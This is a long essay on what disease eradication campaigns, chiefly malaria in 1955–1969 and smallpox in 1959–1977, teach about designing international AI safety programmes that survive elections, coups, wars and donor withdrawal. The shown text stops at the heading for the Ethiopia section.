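# Designing international AI safety programmes that outlast governments: lessons from disease eradication campaigns

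## Disease eradication, AI safety coordination and changes of government

Disease eradication is the permanent, worldwide reduction of infections with a particular pathogen to zero through deliberate effort. Since the early 1900s, health agencies and foundations have tried to eradicate seven human diseases: hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, Guinea worm and polio. Of these, only smallpox has been eradicated, as the World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980. Veterinary services have since eradicated rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle. The campaigns against Guinea worm and polio began in the 1980s and are still running.

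A disease eradication campaign must continue in dozens of countries for at least ten years, and often for thirty. In that time, some of the governments involved will lose elections, fall, or lose interest. AI safety coordination is joint work by states on testing, reporting, limiting or overseeing advanced AI to prevent severe harm. It faces the same difficulty with far less experience, since its first dedicated bodies date only from 2023. Eradication campaigns have a much longer record, though a good part of it is failure.

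### Control, elimination and eradication

Even specialists confuse control, elimination and eradication. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out definitions from a 1997 workshop at Dahlem. Control means reducing a disease to a locally acceptable level and then keeping up the effort, as countries do with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means zero new infections in one country or region, where the effort must continue because infection can return from outside. Eradication means zero new infections worldwide, after which the measures can stop.

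Officials also speak of "elimination as a public health problem". For leprosy, this has meant fewer than one case in 10,000 people, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013). The Dahlem definitions would class that as control rather than elimination.

The share of people who must be immune to eliminate a vaccine-preventable disease depends on how contagious it is. Let R₀ be the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that number drops to R₀(1 − p), and the disease dies out locally once it falls below one. The critical share is therefore 1 − 1/R₀. Polio has an R₀ of about 6, so roughly 83 per cent of people must be immune. The R₀ of measles can be more than twice as high, which raises the critical share above 90 per cent. The formula assumes a perfect vaccine and a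 population that mixes evenly, and real campaigns have neither.

### Why the last cases cost the most

Spending on an eradication campaign does not fall in proportion to the number of cases. Vaccination or treatment has to continue over wide areas until the last infected person is no longer infectious. Surveillance, the organised search for cases, has to become more sensitive as the disease becomes rarer and cover places that report no cases. The remaining infections are also difficult to eliminate because, as Klepac and colleagues point out, they tend to occur among people whom earlier rounds missed: remote or migrant communities, crowded settlements without accurate census data, families who refuse the vaccine, and people living in war zones.

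*The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, cost about $11 for each case prevented between 1986 and 2020. In countries where the worm was still spreading between 2009 and 2014, it puts median spending at $31,224 a year for each case that still occurred, with estimates ranging from $533 to $166,951. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is per case prevented and the second is per remaining case. But a donor reading the annual accounts sees something much closer to the second.

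Stopping can also look sensible to a donor when a disease has nearly vanished and other diseases kill far more people in the same countries. This happened with yaws, a disfiguring bacterial disease that mostly affects poor rural children and can be cured with a single injection of penicillin. *Eradication of Yaws* (Asiedu, Fitzpatrick and Jannin, 2014) describes how WHO and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, supported mass treatment in 46 countries between 1952 and 1964. Teams screened about 300 million people and treated more than 50 million. Cases of yaws and two related infections fell by 95 per cent, to about 2.5 million. The specialised programmes were then gradually merged into general health services, in the expectation that ordinary clinics could find and treat the remaining 5 per cent. But the clinics were too weak to do so, funding and commitment declined, and by the late 1970s yaws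 was resurgent in West Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

Domestic governments can make this mistake too, not only foreign donors. After China's Huai River Basin came close to eliminating malaria in 1987, local governments cut their malaria budgets, and one local disease control centre spent nothing on malaria from 1992 to 2002. The disease resurged from 2003, and *Lessons from failure to success on malaria elimination* lists the cuts among the main causes.

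In *Rethinking disease eradication*, Gebre (2021) questions whether the last cases are worth chasing. Drawing on long experience of the Guinea worm programme, Gebre notes that Ethiopia had struggled with a handful of cases a year for two decades, and argues that a target of "elimination as a public health problem" would have let the work end much earlier and with less damage to other health services. Yaws is an awkward precedent for stopping earlier, since planners in the 1960s thought they could live with a small number of remaining cases and the disease returned. But it returned because ordinary clinics were weak, which tends to support Gebre's concern about damage to other health services.

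### Eradication as a weakest-link good

Controlling a disease costs money every year for ever. Eradicating it costs more for a while, but then everyone can stop vaccinating. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), the economist Scott Barrett calls this saving a "dividend" and concludes that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either fairly modest control or eradication itself. Holding a disease just above zero indefinitely costs nearly as much as eradicating it, and governments must keep vaccinating.

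But no country receives this benefit until the last one succeeds, because every country has to keep vaccinating while the virus circulates anywhere. This makes eradication a weakest-link good, a benefit that all receive only if the least able or least willing participant also succeeds. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, writes the condition as a minimum, so the lowest vaccination rate in any country, rather than the world average, must reach the critical share.

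What will the last country do? Barrett distinguishes four situations:

- Eradication costs the world more than it brings, and governments settle for control.
- The gains are so large that every country would eliminate the disease alone.
- No country gains by eliminating alone, but each gains once all the others have done so. Governments then need only assurance about one another.
- The last country loses by finishing even after all the others have finished, although the world as a whole would gain. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

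Invented numbers can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the last country must spend $20 million to finish and would save $5 million by never vaccinating again, while ninety-nine other countries would save $5 million each. If it finishes, the world as a whole gains $480 million, but the country itself loses $15 million. An outside payment of more than $15 million would make finishing worthwhile for that country. In Barrett's model, the last country has even less reason to act as its neighbours eliminate the disease, because fewer infections cross the border. WHO can make recommendations to a government that holds out and can embarrass it, but cannot punish it.

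Smallpox was a much easier case, at least on paper. Using the official WHO history, Barrett puts the international cost of the campaign at about $100 million, spread over roughly ten years, and the benefit at about $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a permanent yearly saving is worth about 33 times its annual amount, which gives a ratio of benefits to costs of around 450 to 1. The United States alone saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating against a disease already absent from the country. At the same discount rate, that saving was worth about $5 billion, or fifty times the international cost of the campaign.

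The $100 million leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves. Klepac and colleagues give a total cost of $298 million and a ratio of 159 to 1, while Barrett's earlier paper gives about 90 to 1. The American saving is also open to dispute. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US spending on smallpox control at only $15–20 million a year. Yet even a saving of $15 million a year, discounted at 3 per cent, is worth $500 million, five times the international cost. On any of these figures, one rich country could have paid for everything and still saved money.

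During the first seven years of the intensified smallpox campaign, cash contributions from all donors together came to less than $200,000 a year. Barrett's explanation is that each government hoped that others would pay, or thought that they should, and that the savings were spread so thinly within each country that nobody lobbied for them. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) adds that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox and depended on others for help. Money and trained staff can help a programme's weakest member if its government is unable to finish the work, but they may do little if it is unwilling.

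In Barrett's models, countries are fixed players with fixed interests. In practice, a willing government can be replaced by an unwilling one, and a country that has already eliminated a disease can lose the ability to keep it out. In a weakest-link programme, either change in one country is a problem for all the others.

### Four kinds of disruption

"Political instability" covers several quite different events, and they damage different parts of a programme.

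An election that changes policy leaves state institutions in place. The ministry keeps most of its staff, and foreign partners still know whom to call. But the budget and priorities change, so the programme may continue in name with less money or a different aim. A new leader in a one-party state can have much the same effect, sometimes for the better. According to CSIS, the Soviet Union walked out of WHO in 1949, returned in 1956 as Nikita Khrushchev came to power, and proposed eradicating smallpox two years later.

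A coup or revolution removes the people who made the promises. Their successors may disown the agreements or distrust anyone who worked with the old regime. But one authority still controls the territory, and a programme can negotiate with it. The outcome then depends largely on whether the programme's staff, data and working knowledge were with the ousted ministers or with a host organisation that survived the change.

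Civil war is different because no one governs part of the country, and an agreement signed in the capital has little force across the front line. Dowdle lists high vulnerability to war and civil disturbance among the standing weaknesses of eradication programmes, but also lists dialogue across frontiers in wartime among their possible benefits. More money does not necessarily help. Fitzpatrick and colleagues doubt that faster spending would have ended Guinea worm much sooner, because insecurity kept staff out of affected areas for months and sometimes years.

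A major donor can leave while the receiving government is stable and willing to continue, and salaries and searches then stop. The systematic review *Malaria resurgence* gives some evidence of how often funding shortages matter. It examined 75 occasions on which malaria came back and found a weakened control programme among the suggested causes of 68. Investigators blamed a shortage of funds in 37 of those 68, about twice as many as the 17 in which they blamed war or disaster. They blamed complacency or poor execution in 32 and a deliberate decision to stop in 17, and the categories overlap. Only 45 of the 273 causes that the reviewers collected had any in-depth analysis behind them, so the numbers are best read as a tally of what investigators blamed.

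A programme can survive one of these events and fail under another. Foreign staff paid from abroad may stay through a coup but leave when their grant ends. A programme funded from the national budget has the opposite weakness. Gebre notes that the Indian government paid for most of its later yaws programme as part of its five-year plan, and the country reported an end to transmission in 2003. Losing a donor would have done the programme little harm compared with a collapse of the Indian state, which did not happen. The main threat can also change within a single campaign. Fitzpatrick and colleagues attribute the first two missed target dates for Guinea worm to lack of funds, and the third mainly to armed conflict.

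### What AI safety coordination is for

The case for involving more than one government rests largely on harms that cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, give the example of systems that can help people design dangerous chemicals or write code for attacks on infrastructure. A company may build such a system in one country and a criminal may use it in another, so a country's own rules only partly protect it. Governments also hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind their rivals. Ho and colleagues propose joint tasks including safety research, agreement on what the risks are, common standards, compliance checks and, possibly, control over inputs such as compute, the processing power that AI models need.

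These tasks resemble eradication in that one careless participant can undo the work of many careful ones. But none of them has an endpoint like the day vaccination stops, so most look like what public health calls control.

How long AI safety coordination must last depends on the timeline, meaning the expected time until AI can do most of the work of AI research or is otherwise transformative. Forecasters disagree about whether short timelines (under about five years) or long ones (over about fifteen) are closer to the truth. On a short timeline, coordination may have to survive one or two elections in each of the leading countries. On a long timeline, all four kinds of disruption could occur, some of them more than once.

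### Three questions for each case

Survival alone is a weak test of a programme, because an office can keep its staff and budget through a change of government but end up with a different job. A programme that went through a disruption should therefore also be judged on whether its work continued, whether its purpose stayed the same, and whether outsiders could check the result. This last test concerns verification, which means any procedure outsiders use to test a claim or a promise. In eradication, the most formal kind of verification is certification, a finding by an independent commission that a disease has gone.

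Yaws control after 1964 did badly on all three. Asiedu and colleagues found that, of at least 85 countries that had ever reported yaws, only 14 had kept work on it on their public health agendas. The purpose had shifted from stopping transmission to treating the cases that clinics happened to find. Checking was also weak, as a number of countries stopped formally reporting to WHO from 1990, and WHO had no formal system for verifying that transmission had stopped. In 2012, nearly half a century after the mass campaigns ended, the status of yaws was unknown in 71 of the 85 countries.

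## Malaria, 1955–1969: a campaign planned around a deadline

*Anopheles* mosquitoes carry malaria parasites from person to person. In the early twentieth century, specialists disagreed about how to fight the disease. One camp favoured large, fast campaigns against mosquitoes, which had worked during the building of the Panama Canal. The other wanted slower, locally designed work on treatment, drainage and rural health. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) quotes Boyd's summary of the prevailing view in 1939: "malaria control should not be a campaign, it should be a policy".

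The insecticide DDT changed that view. Mosquitoes often rest on the walls of a house after feeding, and DDT sprayed on those walls kept killing them for six months or more, whereas teams had to reapply earlier sprays every week. Shortening the lives of adult mosquitoes also reduces transmission much more than reducing their number does. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite needs roughly ten days to mature before the insect can infect anyone else. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 per cent live through those ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 70 per cent, fewer than 3 per cent do. Halving the number of mosquitoes only halves the number that become infectious. George Macdonald argued this with a mathematical model in the 1950s, which strengthened the case for a worldwide campaign.

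### Why the campaign had a time limit

In 1951 Greece reported the first malaria mosquitoes resistant to DDT. Advocates of eradication took this as a reason to hurry. The UN Economic and Social Council's *862nd Meeting* (1955) records that in May Mr Khalidy, a vice-chairman of UNICEF's board, argued that resistance appeared where teams had sprayed every year for more than six years, so the work had to finish before resistance spread. Under the plan he described, teams would spray all houses for about four years, a specialised service would watch for cases for four more, and ordinary health services would then take over. He said annual spending would have to rise from $14 million to $65 million, but only for a limited period.

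On those figures, each place had a margin of about two years between the end of spraying and the arrival of resistance. Many had already used part of it, since spraying programmes covered some 300 million people by 1955.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the campaign the same month by a large majority. Critics doubted that it could work in areas with poor roads and no health services. They also warned that people protected for a few years would lose their partial immunity and be in more danger if spraying then stopped. The Assembly declined to make WHO the "directing and coordinating authority", as 28 countries had proposed, and limited WHO's role to giving technical advice and coordinating resources. The Assembly also set up a special account for voluntary contributions.

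Most of that money came from the United States. According to the NYU Development Research Institute's *Malaria, past and present* (2011), Paul Russell, the campaign's main architect, had promised the Eisenhower administration that the campaign would win over wavering Cold War allies, end poverty and create demand for American goods. Shah argues in *Why Malaria Persists* that advocates promised a quick victory to get the first funds. Congress voted for a five-year programme, according to Fred Pearce's *How the world let malaria off the hook* in New Scientist. The funding therefore had a time limit, as did DDT, which Russell believed would remain effective for less than a decade.

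### Four phases and one tool

A WHO expert committee designed the campaign in 1956. It defined eradication as ending transmission in a campaign "limited in time" and so perfectly executed that transmission would not resume afterwards. Each country was to go through four phases:

- **Preparation:** staff surveyed the area, mapped houses and trained spray teams.
- **Attack:** the teams sprayed every house in the malarious areas, usually for about four years.
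- **Consolidation:** spraying stopped, and health workers searched for the remaining cases by visiting homes and testing blood.
- **Maintenance:** the general health services watched for infections arriving from abroad.

The riskiest step was from attack to consolidation, because it meant giving up spraying. The committee at first said only that the search for cases should intensify as their number fell to "manageable proportions". Campaign managers found such terms too vague, so the committee's later reports specified when to stop blanket spraying. Detected infections had to be below 0.5 per 1,000 people a year, later 0.1, with blood tests on at least a tenth of the population. A district of a million people therefore had to take at least 100,000 blood samples and find fewer than 500 infections, or 100 under the stricter rule. The committee also told managers to consider what local services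 could handle, but Nájera and colleagues find that managers quickly treated the figures as thresholds for moving to the next phase.

The campaign relied almost entirely on spraying. Programmes gave up draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first the planners thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary. International money went only to countries that accepted both WHO's goal and its method. The planners assumed they already knew enough, so research shrank. Harvard stopped teaching its students about malaria. WHO trained young staff to carry out the standard plan and had little use for experienced malariologists who wanted to adapt it.

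This made problems harder to notice and solve. Scientists confirmed resistance to chloroquine, the main malaria drug, in 1960, but managers gave it little weight because they still expected spraying to stop transmission. They did not acknowledge "problem areas" until the mid-1960s, after evidence from southern Mexico that mosquitoes were avoiding sprayed surfaces. In the Amazon, many people had no bedroom walls to spray.

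### Leaving out tropical Africa

*The Global Health System* points out that the programme was never global, because it excluded much of sub-Saharan Africa from the start. Nobody in 1955 knew how to stop transmission in tropical Africa, and this was one of the main objections at that year's Assembly.

Leaving the hardest region until later can be sensible if planners decide what must happen first and then work towards it. Some such preparation took place in Africa. The United Nations' *The World Health Organization (WHO)*, a yearbook chapter on 1957, describes a research team studying *Anopheles gambiae*, a highly efficient African carrier of malaria, in the Belgian Congo, Dahomey, Liberia and Uganda. Pilot projects tested spraying in several countries. In 1962 WHO began a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa, to build the health services that consolidation would need. But this came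 seven years after the campaign's launch, and nobody had worked out what minimum service would be enough. The pilots also produced no lasting gains. In Pare and Taveta, on the border between Kenya and what is now Tanzania, malaria was back at its old level within three years of the project's end.

It is difficult to call Africa's delay sequencing, because if mosquitoes were going to become resistant to DDT within a decade, Africa's turn would come after the only tool had stopped working. Planners who believed that should have been developing a second tool for Africa from the start. "Avoidance" seems the fairer word for the years before 1962, although a full African campaign in 1955 would probably have failed too, and could have left people with less immunity than before.

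### Sri Lanka: from 17 cases to half a million

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a model country where malariologists went to train. It adopted DDT spraying in 1945. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* notes that officials cut spraying in 1954 as cases declined, but quickly brought the teams back when malaria rose. The government accepted a five-year eradication plan in 1956 and launched it in 1958. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* explains that the country skipped the preparatory phase because it already had good facilities. The dry zone began in the attack phase, and the other zones, where nobody had found active transmission, began in the consolidation phase.

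| Year | Reported malaria cases | Stage of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 2.8 million | Early DDT spraying |
| 1953 | 91,990 | Before the first cut in spraying |
| 1963 | 17 | Last year of the attack phase |
| 1964 | 150 | Spraying stops and consolidation begins |
| 1967, July to September | 800 | First large outbreak |
| 1969 | about 538,000 | Nationwide epidemic |
| 1975 | 400,700 | Second epidemic |

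Sri Lanka had 17 malaria cases in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. With about ten million inhabitants, the country could have had 900 cases and still met WHO's stricter threshold. The authorities stopped spraying in 1964 because the plan prescribed it and, according to *Prevention of re-establishment of malaria*, because they hoped to prevent insecticide resistance. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* reports that they also disbanded many of the spray teams.

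Cases rose gradually from 1965. *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* describes how infection then reached a gem-mining centre and a religious centre, where many people gathered, and spread from there to the rest of the malarious areas. The epidemic infected an estimated 500,000 to 1.5 million people. Only 58 deaths were recorded, probably because most infections involved *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the less dangerous malaria parasites. Sri Lanka's epidemic of 1934–35 had killed about 80,000 people.

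The cut in 1954 had done much less damage because the teams still existed and officials reacted fast. After 1964 the surveillance system failed to respond to years of deterioration, although people there had known for three decades that epidemics came back periodically. By the time the teams returned, many mosquitoes were resistant to DDT. No war or revolution had interrupted the programme, and the country had met the numerical test for stopping. That test counted the remaining cases but did not measure whether anyone would notice and act if they increased. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* lists further large epidemics up to 1999. *Technical and operational underpinnings of malaria elimination from Sri Lanka* reports that local transmission ended only in 2012 and that WHO certified the country malaria-free in 2016.

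### When the money fell

In 1963, the year Sri Lanka recorded 17 malaria cases, the United States stopped paying into WHO's special account. It had provided more than 85 per cent of the total, so WHO could now give far less technical help. American support did not end there, although popular accounts often suggest that it did. *Malaria Control In Developing Countries* (1982), an audit by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), shows that the United States approved $407 million in direct grants and loans to national programmes between 1957 and 1969. US payments into the special funds of WHO and its American regional body came to only about $42 million between 1955 and 1980.

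The loss of expertise came later and was more complete, as neither the US aid agency, USAID, nor WHO reliably preserved the campaign's working knowledge. The United States had 62 malaria staff overseas in 1965, 41 in 1970 and three in 1975. A presidential directive in 1968 limited the number of government employees abroad, and in 1970 USAID decided to rely on WHO for advisers. But WHO cut its approved posts from 121 to 91, and only two of the American advisers transferred to it.

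India shows how a fixed-term commitment could undermine a programme that was working. USAID supplied DDT from the end of the 1950s, and cases fell from perhaps 100 million a year early in the century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the commitment ended, India could neither make nor buy enough insecticide, and in 1965–66 it was more than 30 per cent short. By 1976 cases had risen to 6 million.

The campaign had already stalled when rich countries began banning DDT, which New Scientist dates to 1969. Some writers blame environmentalists for turning the world against DDT, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) may well have weakened enthusiasm. Donors were also finding other uses for their money, including smallpox. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, smallpox had been getting only $100,000–200,000 a year from WHO while malaria took a large part of the budget.

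By 1967 so many areas had gone back from the consolidation phase to the attack phase that the World Health Assembly asked for a review of the whole strategy. The resulting *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969) accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon and called control there a "necessary and valid step" towards eradication. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* notes that WHO never officially abandoned the goal of eradication. But UNICEF and other agencies moved their money to general health programmes once they understood that eradication would take much longer. Oil shortages then pushed up insecticide prices. Reported cases in WHO's South-East Asia region rose from 1.8 million in 1972 to 7.3 million in 1976.

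### What the resurgence review can and cannot show

The broadest evidence on why malaria returns comes from *Malaria resurgence*, a 2012 systematic review by Justin Cohen and colleagues. They searched medical databases for reports of malaria "resurging" or "re-emerging", found 927 separate records and read 393 of them in full. They counted an event as a resurgence if cases rose for more than one year or season in a place where control measures had previously reduced them. This left 208 reports of 75 events in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Two reviewers then classified every suggested cause.

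Weakened programmes were a suggested cause of 91 per cent of the 75 events, and a shortage of funds was a suggested cause of about half. Insecticide resistance, the danger that had justified the rush in 1955, was suggested for only 14. This may understate its importance, since replacing DDT with a more expensive insecticide can look like a funding problem in the records.

Political change also disrupted some campaigns. In Ethiopia, USAID and WHO stopped their funding in 1974 after a military regime overthrew the government. Teams sprayed 117,040 houses that year and 8,139 in 1985. In Zanzibar, spraying cut the share of people infected from 76 per cent in 1957 to under 5 per cent in 1967. The islands' leader, Sheikh Karume, then suspended it because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". By 1973, 54 per cent of people on the main island were infected.

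Because the review started from resurgences, it can't show how often malaria stayed away after a programme lost its funding. That would require a comparison with places that made similar cuts. The reviewers also didn't test whether the suggested causes were true. In 27 of the 45 claims backed by in-depth analysis, the suggested cause was a weakened programme, which supports the general finding but is a small base. The review also counts a slight rise the same as a national epidemic. Some of the reviewers' organisations had received money from the Gates Foundation or the Global Fund, both large funders of malaria work, so a conclusion in favour of steady funding suited them. Even so, the Indian and Ethiopian cases are hard to explain without that conclusion.

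### What the campaign achieved

Donald Roberts, an entomologist who worked on the early programmes in Brazil, thinks in retrospect that global eradication was never achievable, but he rejects the idea that the campaign failed. It cleared malaria from southern Brazil, where most people lived, and lifted "a huge burden of disease and death". The GAO reports that by 1970 eradication and control programmes had freed about 727 million people from malaria, some 53 per cent of the affected population. Many of these gains lasted. *Malaria resurgence* cites a list of 50 programmes that eliminated the disease, mostly during the campaign, and found later resurgences in only four. Taiwan kept malaria out even though conditions there favoured transmission and it had depended on donors.

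It is harder to say how much of this was due to the campaign. *A sticky situation* notes that economic development was shrinking malaria's range in the same years. The NYU Development Research Institute objects that most of the 18 countries that eradicated malaria by 1970 already had it fairly well under control. Nájera and colleagues largely agree, noting that the countries on WHO's register of successes had not been highly malarious. Those countries' records suggest that elimination may first require a long control programme that builds up a rural health service. Five years of spraying could not replace such a service, which the slower camp had wanted to build in the 1930s.

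## Smallpox, 1959–1977: a campaign carried through wars and revolutions

Smallpox was an easier target than malaria. The variola virus infected only people, so there were no mosquitoes to fight. Almost every patient had a visible rash, and survivors were immune. One vaccination gave years of protection and left a scar that survey teams could count. The virus had two forms. Variola major killed up to 28 per cent of patients in some outbreaks in Bangladesh. Variola minor, the only form the campaign's teams found in Ethiopia, killed about 2 per cent.

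But the virus lasted longest in places where governments were weak, at war or about to fall.

### A Soviet proposal and a narrow vote

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Assembly that WHO eradicate smallpox. The Assembly agreed in 1959 and called on all countries to run mass vaccination campaigns. It gave the work very little money for the next seven years because malaria had priority in the budget.

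In 1966 WHO's Director-General proposed an intensified ten-year programme. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, the plan forecast $48.5 million in international assistance. WHO's regular budget was to supply a third of it, starting with $2.4 million in 1967. Some delegates doubted that WHO could spend so much and proposed $1 million instead. The larger budget passed with only two votes more than the required two-thirds majority.

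The doubters were partly right. In 1967 the South-East Asia region had the largest allocation, $815,000, but spent only about $295,000 of it because nobody had yet drawn up the country plans. By 1969 most countries had started work, and the programme was short of money instead.

Both superpowers had reasons to back the programme. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. The Soviets could also make large amounts of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives heat far better than liquid vaccine. The United States stood to save the cost of vaccinating its own people. President Johnson's administration also wanted a project for the UN's International Cooperation Year in 1965, and American teams were already vaccinating against measles in West Africa.

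The United States and the Soviet Union could both help without depending much on each other. The United States paid for almost all the outside assistance in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine to several Asian countries and some African ones. An American physician, Donald Henderson, ran the smallpox unit at WHO headquarters in Geneva, and laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow tested specimens. Neither government had to reveal anything of military value or trust the other with its own security.

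### Progress before 1967

The familiar story begins in 1967, with Henderson's unit and American epidemiologists. *International Health and the Limits of its Global Influence*, a study of Bhutan's part in the campaign, criticises heroic accounts of the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC). It also notes that Henderson co-wrote the official history. Much of the detailed evidence about the campaign comes from the people who ran it.

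The official history's own figures support some of the criticism. East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh in 1971, reported 79,060 smallpox cases in 1958 and only 69 in 1964, according to the chapter *Bangladesh*. The Pakistani government had launched a mass vaccination campaign between those years. China, then outside WHO, eliminated the disease in the 1960s without the intensified programme.

However, the gains in East Pakistan didn't last. Reported cases rose to 9,039 in 1968, although vaccinators claimed nearly 33 million vaccinations that year in a population of 63 million. They were repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren and others who were easy to reach, and missing the rest. Major epidemics had also tended to come every four to seven years, so part of the earlier fall may have been the usual lull between them.

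### How surveillance and containment worked

Mass vaccination tries to protect enough of a population that the virus dies out. Surveillance and containment instead concentrates on finding each chain of infection and vaccinating around it. By 1975 teams in Bangladesh were following a detailed routine:

1. **Find the cases.** Searchers showed a picture of a smallpox patient in markets, schools and tea-stalls, and offered a reward for news of an outbreak.
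2. **Isolate the patient.** Four hired guards kept the patient at home and vaccinated every visitor. The programme supplied food and water if the household needed them.
3. **Vaccinate outwards.** Workers vaccinated the household at once, then listed and vaccinated everyone within half a mile.
4. **Look for more cases.** They searched houses, markets and schools within two miles, and checked people living close to the patient for fever.
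5. **Trace the contacts.** Staff worked out who had infected the patient and whom the patient had met. If someone had left the area, they alerted colleagues by messenger, telegram or radio.
6. **Come back.** A village stayed on the list of infected places until six weeks had passed without a new case.

This could work because smallpox spread between villages slowly enough for a team to contain it in time, as a 1967 study of 132 villages in East Pakistan had shown. Investigators found 30 outbreaks over a year, with 119 cases. Thirteen outbreaks consisted of a single case, and 24 died out after fewer than two rounds of transmission. When the investigators could trace the source, it was usually a large city.

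The same villages also showed the limits of mass vaccination. About 81 per cent of the people examined had vaccination scars. But East Pakistan had some 428 people per square kilometre, so that coverage would still have left about 80 people without a scar in every square kilometre. The Somali desert seldom had more than one or two people per square kilometre, vaccinated or not.

By November 1970, East Pakistan's mass campaign had vaccinated 4.5 million people that year, little more than 6 per cent of the population. At that rate, covering the country would have taken more than ten years. Meanwhile, five surveillance teams, later joined by ten more, investigated outbreaks in the few districts that still had smallpox, and contained the last known outbreak in August. Their timing was also lucky, because transmission usually fell in late spring and the previous epidemic had peaked in 1968.

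Containment reduces the area in which people need vaccinating, but workers still have to search everywhere else for cases. *Smallpox and its Eradication* describes how each search worker in India covered one village or section of a city a day, while a supervisor checked villages at random. Searching is easier than vaccinating, though, because news of an illness travels. In 1972 two men spent 14 days searching a mountainous part of Ethiopia with 275,000 inhabitants. None of the officials, village leaders or health workers knew of any smallpox, but five people at markets and schools did. All five described the same outbreak, which was between two and nine hours' walk away. A later survey confirmed that it was the only one in the area.

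This made the method well suited to war zones. A team could learn about a place it could not enter, and it needed access to a few villages for a few weeks instead of the whole territory for years.

### Nigeria and southern Sudan

In late 1966 a team in eastern Nigeria led by William Foege, an American doctor, ran short of vaccine and used what it had to vaccinate people around known outbreaks. By the time the region seceded as Biafra in 1967, transmission there had largely stopped. Health officials on both sides of the civil war kept cooperating across the front. The foreign advisers in the east had to leave, which ended the programme's direct supervision there, but most of the work was already done. Stanley Foster, the chief smallpox adviser in Nigeria, held his post from 1966 to 1972, through the whole war. African governments paid local salaries, WHO covered petrol and vehicle repairs,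 and the United States paid for most other things.

In southern Sudan, rebel groups reported smallpox from areas outside government control, which gave health staff some information while the fighting lasted. Sudan had seemed free of the disease in 1967 until cases from Ethiopia reinfected it. The country ended transmission in late 1972, some months after a peace agreement with the southern rebels, so it is hard to say how much the reports alone achieved.

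### Bangladesh, 1971–1975

East Pakistan had been free of known smallpox for seven months when civil war broke out in March 1971. Ten million people fled to India and most health work stopped. Surveillance team leaders kept travelling at considerable risk to look for cases, and found none.

Smallpox came back through the refugee camps. India was already short of money, and the refugees added to the strain (Harvard School of Public Health, 2025). The central government had ordered vaccination in all the camps, but at the Salt Lake Camp near Calcutta, which held 200,000–300,000 people, the relief agency in charge of medical care didn't carry it out. West Bengal officials would not let national or WHO staff inspect the state's camps. Camp staff then mistook the first smallpox cases for chickenpox.

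In January 1972 an epidemiologist in the United States thought he recognised smallpox in a television film of the camp. He telephoned the CDC, which telephoned WHO, which contacted the Indian government. West Bengal's health director denied there were any cases, but an Indian official flew to Calcutta and found many. By then Bangladesh was independent, and some 50,000 refugees had left the camp for home.

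*Bangladesh* attributes 223,000 cases and more than 40,000 deaths between 1972 and 1975 to this failure, assuming that vaccination in the camps would have prevented all of them. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because India had smallpox until 1975 and people crossed the border constantly. But the failure certainly led to a national epidemic in a country that had no known cases before.

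| Year | Reported cases | Estimated cases | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 10,754 | 91,415 | 12% |
| 1973 | 32,711 | 81,906 | 40% |
| 1974 | 16,485 | 33,390 | 49% |
| 1975 | 13,798 | 16,628 | 83% |

The estimates, which come from a later survey of facial scars, show that cases fell every year, and by half in 1975. Because the teams were getting better at finding cases, the reported numbers alone would have suggested that things got much worse in 1973 and improved only a little in 1975.

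Some of the worst setbacks came from ordinary government decisions. In November 1973, when perhaps 150–175 villages were infected, the government merged the malaria programme's field staff with other health workers. It pulled nearly everyone except the smallpox surveillance teams out of the field for four weeks of training. The reorganised service then spent about two months filling in family health cards. By April 1974 there were 949 infected villages. An emergency plan reduced the number to 91 by October, but floods and famine drove people out of the north. The government then bulldozed city slums and scattered another 50,000–100,000 people, some of them infected.

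The Secretary of Health added to the trouble by repeatedly ordering local staff to stop containing outbreaks and vaccinate everyone instead. He also made senior staff promise to resign if anyone found smallpox after a set date, so they hid cases. A 1976 survey found that 91 per cent of the population had been vaccinated, so another mass campaign would have added little.

The programme recovered in 1975 under an emergency directive from the president. Sweden's aid agency gave $3.5 million, and spending rose from $12,000 a month to $125,000 a week. The number of infected villages fell from 1,280 in April to 131 in July.

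On 15 August army officers assassinated the president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman. The new authorities closed the borders and stopped radio communications for two weeks. Smallpox staff hid their vehicles around the country in case soldiers seized them, and field teams kept working. The last patient, a three-year-old girl named Rahima Banu, fell ill on 16 October. When another coup and local fighting followed in November, the UN recalled its personnel to the capital, but the WHO smallpox staff stayed in the field. The coups did the programme much less harm than the reorganisation of 1973 had, partly because few infected villages were left by then. A new wave of refugees could still have undone the work, but none came.

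### Ethiopia, 1967–1976

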